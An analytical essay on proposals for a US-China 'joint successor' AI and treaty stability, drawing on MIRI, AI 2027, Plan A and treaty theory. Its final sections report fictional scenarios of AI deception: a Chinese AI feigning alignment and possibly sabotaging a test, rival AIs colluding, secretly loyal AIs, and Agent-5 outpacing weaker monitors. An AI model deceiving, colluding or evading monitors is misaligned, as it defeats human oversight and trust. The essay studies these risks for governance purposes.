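MIRI argues that states are entitled to stop one another from building superintelligence, because one built anywhere would threaten everyone. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, this is a strong argument for a ban. It is a much weaker argument for a joint successor with broad aims, because preventing a country from building something dangerous does not require deciding how that country should live. The two powers could weaken this objection by giving the successor a narrow task, such as enforcing limits on AI, and leaving other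 questions to governments. Other states would still need evidence that the successor would stay within that task.

Scher and colleagues propose a council that can expand, and they expect it may later include other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI. But each existing member could veto a candidate, so Beijing might refuse Japan and Washington might refuse Russia. The UN Security Council is not an encouraging precedent, since it has expanded only once, in 1965, and its five permanent members are still the only ones with a veto.

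A treaty could include more states from the beginning. MIRI's researchers wrote *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* for the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This draft gives other countries much more say than the later draft of November 2025.

| | Draft on the book's website | Draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by region | The United States and China, with room to expand |
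| Council decisions | Usually by majority | By consensus |
| Role of other parties | An annual conference with one vote each | They may recommend changes and attend if invited |
| Who pays | All parties | Council members |

The broader council answers the consent objection better, but eight members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre against that country's wishes, which neither power is likely to accept. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council as quicker to respond, and speed may matter if AI is advancing. A compromise might let the wider membership control the successor's aims while the two powers keep control of inspections.

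Seats for states that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain would be easier to obtain, since the two powers need those states anyway. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent. It reserves some seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest by election. However, such seats would reward countries for owning factories and do nothing for the many that have none. China might also see them as extra American votes. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply. Taiwan has endorsed the group's principles.

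Taiwan could not expect a seat, because Beijing regards it as part of China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept the rules without a vote on them.

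Shared benefits would probably appeal to more countries than seats would. Before the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Offering computing power, training and access to the joint successor would match the governments' priority.

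Free use of the system would not fully satisfy countries that had no part in designing it. The UN's scientific panel on AI concluded that the gap between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as from unequal access. Free use would improve these countries' access but might leave them with even less influence than before.

Outsiders could also organise themselves. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition of smaller countries that would use trade restrictions to press others, including the superpowers, to accept a verified ban. Existing groups are divided between the two rivals. The US-led Pax Silica has 24 signatories, and 29 countries have signed the agreement for China's World AI Cooperation Organization. If countries from both groups jointly demanded a role, Washington and Beijing would find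 it harder to dismiss them as the other side's clients. Their best chance would come before the chip factories switched to making the successor's chips, while the two powers still needed their cooperation and could still change the design.

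## Must a joint successor be global to be stable?

Whether Washington and Beijing would have to meet such a demand depends on whether a joint successor could last without the rest of the world. People who say an AI agreement must be global may mean that every state has to join it, that it has to cover nearly all AI chips, or that someone must be able to stop a dangerous project in any country.

An agreement can be global in one of these senses and not in the others. If 190 states joined and one with a million chips stayed out, membership would be almost universal but coverage would have a dangerous gap. An agreement between only the United States and China would have two members, but they have about 82 percent of the world's AI chips.

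### How global the proposals are

Scher and colleagues write that a halt to superintelligence research "must extend to all countries", since reckless developers would otherwise carry on while cautious ones stopped. They expect nearly every state to join a treaty led by the United States and China, and think the two powers could suppress dangerous projects in any that refused. In a separate post, MIRI describes partial adoption as "not a deal-breaker" if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

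MIRI's position therefore depends on global enforcement, and membership matters mainly because it makes enforcement easier, since every country that stays out has to be monitored. That burden is heaviest when the agreement is new, because there are many outsiders and few members to share the work, and small countries may hesitate to join for that reason. MIRI wants at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has, but the only outsiders it treats as indispensable are those that already own very large numbers of chips.

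The requirement is much weaker in Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*. Its joint successor, Consensus-1, needs only a supermajority of the chips in the two powers, and no other state has to sign anything.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, takes a third approach. The United States and China would monitor nearly all AI compute, and many companies in many countries would keep building their own models.

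| Proposal | Every state a member? | Nearly all chips covered? | Enforcement everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Wanted, but not essential | Yes, all large clusters | Yes |
| Consensus-1 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | No | No, a supermajority in two countries | Not discussed |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | No, others join later | Yes, 98 to 99 percent | Mainly through the chip supply |

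### What the supermajority claim covers

In *AI 2027*, the supermajority is meant to deter an attack. Once most chips on both sides are running the new AI, a government would have to win "a tough civil war" against its own data centres before it could attack the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how large the supermajority must be.

This argument is about one party attacking the other, and it doesn't apply to outsiders. A third country has no treaty-enforcing chips at home, so nothing there would turn against its government if it attacked one of the powers or secretly built a stronger AI.

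The converted chips would be used only to find hidden data centres that break the treaty, and a country that never signed would not be breaking it. The joint successor would act against such a country only if its designers had instructed it to, and other states would probably resent that instruction more than any other.

If the two powers converted a two-thirds supermajority of their chips, the joint successor would run on about 55 percent of the world's AI compute, against 18 percent for all outsiders together. That lead is reassuring if the successor is at least as good as the outsiders' models, but an outsider with a much better model might match it with fewer chips.

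Outsiders could also change the balance by taking sides. Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute, China 10 and everyone else 18, and the Americans defect when half their chips have been converted. Alone, they would have the 36 unconverted units against 46, which is the 36 converted units plus China's 10. If every outsider joined them, they would have 54 against 46. A lone American defector loses its advantage once 43 percent of its chips are converted, while one with every outsider's support keeps it until 56 percent. Since many of those outsiders are American allies, Beijing could reasonably ask for more than a bare majority of American chips to be converted.

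Theft could also help an outsider. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies often steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but this doesn't help Russia because it has no large AI project that could use them. Stolen weights would be more useful, and stealing them might not take long. In the same story, China steals an American model in under two hours by copying its weights in 25 pieces from 25 servers.

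### Plan A: monitor nearly everything, keep many developers

Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each other's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the share of AI compute in data centres large enough to declare at about 99 percent. The two figures measure slightly different things, but either would mean far higher coverage than the two countries could reach by converting only their own chips.

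If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 percent would be some 300,000, and anyone who had them all in one place could repeat GPT-4's training run in under a day. The AI Futures Project nonetheless calculates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues would worry about the number of chips rather than their share of the world total.

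The disagreement is partly about whether the monitored developers keep advancing. Under MIRI's halt they stop, so even a slow hidden project gains on them. Under Plan A they keep advancing, up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate, and a hidden project with 1.5 percent of the compute falls further behind. A joint successor could fit either case, depending on whether its designers let it improve.

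Other countries would eventually join Plan A as observers with little voting power. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten describes their participation as not strictly necessary, on the assumption that no other country can do much with AI. *AI 2027* makes the same assumption.

Plan A has no equivalent of Consensus-1. Kokotajlo thinks that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible and wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders, so the plan does not rely on keeping a margin over them. Developers would pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Around 2040, if researchers were very sure that the AIs were aligned, governments would give them control of things like nuclear weapons but keep making policy themselves. Each country could still build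 AIs with its own values, and those AIs would bargain with one another.

The plan also covers what happens if the agreement collapses. Compute would keep growing while the agreement lasted, so the race would otherwise restart with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute as before. Kokotajlo therefore wants the data centres built after the deal destroyed if it breaks down, and each power would be able to destroy the other's. Supporters call this mutually assured compute destruction.

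### Who decides, and would anyone sign?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has detailed rules for making compute visible and for destroying it, but none for settling disputes short of that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators accept this, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic asks whether the plan is to settle such disputes through "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis."

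Voting would not obviously help, because two voters who disagree cannot form a majority, and neither power would want a third country to have the deciding vote. The same difficulty would arise earlier with a joint successor, because the two governments would have to settle their disagreements before they could write its goals.

The critic also doubts that the threat of destruction would work as nuclear deterrence does. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but only a panel of experts who often disagree could say that a rival was about to start an intelligence explosion. A government whose economy relied less on AI chips might destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage. And China, which leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, may not think an American lead of about eight months in AI requires such an invasive deal.

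Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would improve on the present even with so little structure, and that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up or did not see a gap of a few months as dangerous, though Washington might then have more. His reply is fair as a comparison with the status quo, but it doesn't fully answer the critic's point that governments might refuse to sign without a procedure, since they would be trading a vague risk from AI for a rival with a definite power to cripple their economy.

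Another commenter thought that any plan to spread power could be changed slightly to leave power with the governments carrying it out, and that those governments would prefer the changed version. A reader of the AI Futures Project similarly doubted that Washington could have both a deal with China and a competitive private industry, because a government that truly expected superintelligence would probably take over the companies. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's writers put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

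### A condition for stability

The proposals differ so much that it helps to state what a handover has to achieve, whoever belongs to it. Let P(t) be the ability of the best AI that the two powers can use t months into the handover, and O(t) that of the strongest outsider. Both are measured in months of progress at the leaders' former pace. The margin is M(t) = P(t) − O(t). A handover is stable if two things hold at every t:

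- M(t) is greater than zero.
- Each party expects to do better by staying in than by resuming its own programme.

Neither condition includes the number of member states, so that number matters only insofar as it affects how fast outsiders advance and what a party could gain by leaving.

The conditions can also conflict. Early in a handover, a government can still restart its national programme, so it becomes more likely to leave if it sees an outsider catching up. Later it can no longer restart the programme, which reassures the other party but leaves both dependent on the joint successor to stay ahead of outsiders.

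The handover is most vulnerable when the two powers have retired most of their old systems and the joint successor is not yet at full strength. Chips may be out of service while engineers refit them, and the successor may be running on only a few. It may also be less capable than the systems it replaces if its designers have made it simple enough for both sides to inspect. The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues avoids this problem because superintelligent AIs design Consensus-1 and factories produce its chips within months.

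The two powers could run the old systems until the new one was ready, but each would keep the means to race for longer. The first condition favours retiring the old systems late, while the second favours retiring them early, at least between equal powers.

### A worked example

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the two powers freeze their national systems on the day the handover starts, the strongest outsider is 12 months behind, and the handover takes 18 months. If the outsider advances at half the leaders' former pace, it makes nine months of progress and is still three months behind at the end. At their full former pace, it catches up at month 12 and finishes six months ahead.

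The joint successor might also improve during the handover. The table assumes that it starts level with the frozen systems and shows its lead over the outsider after 18 months, with a minus sign where the outsider is ahead.

| Outsider's pace | Successor does not improve | Successor improves at a quarter of the former pace | Successor improves at half the former pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the former pace | 7.5 months | 12 months | 16.5 months |
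| Half | 3 months | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| Full | −6 months | −1.5 months | 3 months |

If the successor starts out weaker than the systems it replaces, its lead over outsiders is smaller. Suppose it is six months behind those systems, and the two powers shut them down at month 12. An outsider working at half the powers' pace has made six months of progress by then, so it matches the successor on the day of the switch. If the successor does not improve, the outsider is three months ahead by month 18. Running the old systems for another six months would only delay the outsider's lead, unless engineers used the time to improve the successor.

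Coverage affects the result by slowing outsiders. Assume that an outsider controls all the chips the agreement misses, that its pace is proportional to that supply, and that it goes at half pace when coverage is 82 percent, the two powers' present share.

| Coverage | Outsider's pace | Margin after 18 months | When it overtakes a frozen successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83% of the former pace | −3 months | after 14 months |
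| 82% | 50% | 3 months | after 2 years |
| 91% | 25% | 7.5 months | after 4 years |
| 98.5% | 4% | 11 months | after 24 years |

The last column matters most for a system that its designers intend to be permanent. If a successor's capabilities are frozen, any outsider that keeps improving at a steady pace will eventually overtake it. It therefore needs enforcement that can stop the strongest outsider's progress, wherever that outsider is. A successor that improves at least as fast as outsiders do can last even with several countries outside. But its designers would have to keep making it more capable, and each new version could introduce a flaw that earlier inspections had ruled out.

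Sudden advances are a serious problem for both kinds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that algorithms account for about half of all progress, so an advance of that size would equal around 11 months of progress here. An outsider that made one could close nearly all of the 12-month gap at once, whatever the coverage, and the two powers might have no warning.

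Inspectors cannot easily monitor ideas, and the two powers might find the same shortcut in AI development. In the discussion of Plan A hosted by the AI Futures Project, one participant suggested stationing Chinese researchers in American laboratories and vice versa, with strict limits on publication. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could use it in secret. Global membership would not help with this problem, since the likely defectors would be the two founding members.

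### What treaty theory predicts

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett analysed two models of why countries keep treaties that no world government can enforce. In one, countries choose whether to sign, and the signatories and the rest then act in their own interests. In the other, they meet repeatedly and can punish one another, but only with punishments they would not rather call off when the time came. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

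Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) uses a simpler version in which all countries are identical. In its basic case, a country that cooperates bears a cost c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit b. If z countries cooperate, each of them gets bz − c and each of the others gets bz. Because c is greater than b, no country would cooperate on its own.

Suppose there are 200 countries, and each signatory bears a cost of 10 to give every country a benefit of 4. With three signatories, each receives 12, a net gain of 2. If one left, the other two would each receive only 8, so they would stop too, and the one that left would lose its gain. All three therefore stay. A fourth signatory could leave safely, because the other three would carry on without it. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table.

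| Benefit to every country from each cooperator | Countries in a stable treaty | Gain to each if all 200 cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 790 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 50 |
| 0.0502 | 200 | 0.04 |

In Barrett's model, a treaty can keep every country in only when there is almost nothing to gain from it. If the gains from controlling superintelligence are enormous, as MIRI believes, the model predicts that a few countries will sign and the rest will benefit without joining. A two-power handover with many outsiders would be the normal result.

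The model leaves out several features of AI, including that countries differ and two of them own most of the chips. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a study of space debris, cites later work by Barrett and by McGinty finding that larger treaties might be possible when countries differ in their costs and benefits. One of its tests for a stable coalition is whether the members' total gain exceeds the sum of what each could get by leaving alone. If it does, the members who gain most can compensate the others for staying, as Washington and Beijing might with chips or access to the joint successor.

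Barrett also assumes that each extra cooperator adds the same benefit, whereas MIRI thinks a single incautious project could undo everyone else's restraint. If every government believed that, staying out to build a superintelligence would make no sense, since the builder would die with the rest. The agreement would then hold without much punishment. If one capable government did not believe it, the others would have to stop that government or their restraint would be wasted. The agreement's stability therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders share the two powers' fear.

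Perhaps Barrett's most useful finding for a handover is that a threat strong enough to stop a country from leaving a treaty is also strong enough to stop it from cheating, so the hard part is persuading countries to take part. Proposals for AI agreements tend to give the most detail on catching cheats, through measures such as chip registers and tamper-proof devices. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits did address participation, and Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had nothing similar. Denying chips to non-parties would be the obvious equivalent for AI.

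### Fewer competitors, fewer shortcuts

A handover might also be safer because it would leave fewer developers racing. Scher and colleagues describe AI companies as stuck in a collective action problem and cite *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between zero and some maximum, then chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. A team's progress is its skill minus its care. The team with the most progress wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's care.

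Suppose the teams can see each other's skill and think losing is as bad as a disaster. The runner-up has nothing to lose, so it will drop all precautions if that would let it win. To stay ahead, the leader can then take only as much care as its lead allows. As more teams enter, the gap between the best two tends to shrink, so the leader takes less care. The table gives the average chance of disaster under those assumptions.

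| Number of teams | Skill ranges from 0 to 1 | Skill ranges from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 32% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |

Competition is less dangerous in the right-hand column because skill varies more, so the leader is usually further ahead and can take more care without being overtaken. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that less hostility between teams reduces the danger, and that more information about rivals increases it. The finding on information may not apply to Plan A, which would make all AI research public, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements and can use the information only to decide how many precautions to skip.

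Two powers that merged their programmes would remove one competitor, and possibly the closest one. They would gain little safety if an outsider was almost as advanced as the partner had been. The size of the joint successor's lead matters more for safety than the number of its members, since a successor with a comfortable lead could be slow and careful even if 20 countries stayed outside.

The model is very simple. It assumes that teams race only once, that their skill never changes, and that caution always slows them down. It also treats a lone developer as perfectly safe, because a developer with no rival has no reason to hurry, but a lone developer would not be safe if it made an honest mistake.

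### Who would notice a flawed successor?

Many people would find a joint successor more frightening if no states or developers remained outside it. If it were misaligned or a small group had captured it, no other system would be strong enough to resist. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the misaligned Consensus-1 "has no rival". By then the two governments have given up the systems they might have used to fight it.

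Having a rival does not guarantee a working check. In the story's slowdown ending, the American AI strongly suspects that China's DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts and offer to prove it if they can see the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but agree to run an American-designed test using their own older models. The test finds nothing wrong, and the Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 has sabotaged it. In the race ending, the Chinese AI recognises what its American counterpart is doing and makes a deal with it. An outside check works only if the checker can detect the problem, will be believed, and has no reason to collude.

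The value of an independent outsider depends on whether a sound AI could contain a flawed one. Suppose, for illustration, that the joint successor and an outsider's system each have a 10 percent chance of being dangerously flawed, and that the flaws are independent. If a sound system can contain a flawed one, disaster requires both to be flawed, and adding the outsider cuts the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. If a single flawed system is enough to cause disaster, as MIRI fears, adding the outsider raises the risk to 19 percent.

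The flaws in outsiders' systems would probably be correlated with the successor's, because outsiders often build on published weights or distil the leaders' models, and would use similar training methods. An outsider with different methods would be a better check on the successor, but the two powers would understand that outsider's system less well.

A joint successor could also be captured. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how a president or company head with formal authority over an AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to them. A successor that put its treaty above all later orders would resist such an order from either government once it was running. The danger is greater during design, when the two governments could agree to build in protection for themselves against their own citizens or everyone else. Outsiders who could only use the system would find this hard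 to prove.

Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest defences against power grabs, including published principles for what advice an AI may give, and sharing some abilities widely so that no faction has much better tools than the others. Plan A applies a version of this to the AIs themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten, AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything an AI does and report anything suspicious to people. A handover could keep some of this monitoring by letting outside states run their own monitoring models on the successor's records, without giving them enough chips to compete with it.

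Such monitors would have to be weaker than the system they were watching. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's older models can still read most of Agent-4's research and flag some of its lies, but they are useless against its successor, Agent-5. As the two powers widen the joint successor's lead, outsiders become less likely to overtake it, but also less likely to notice when something has gone wrong with it.
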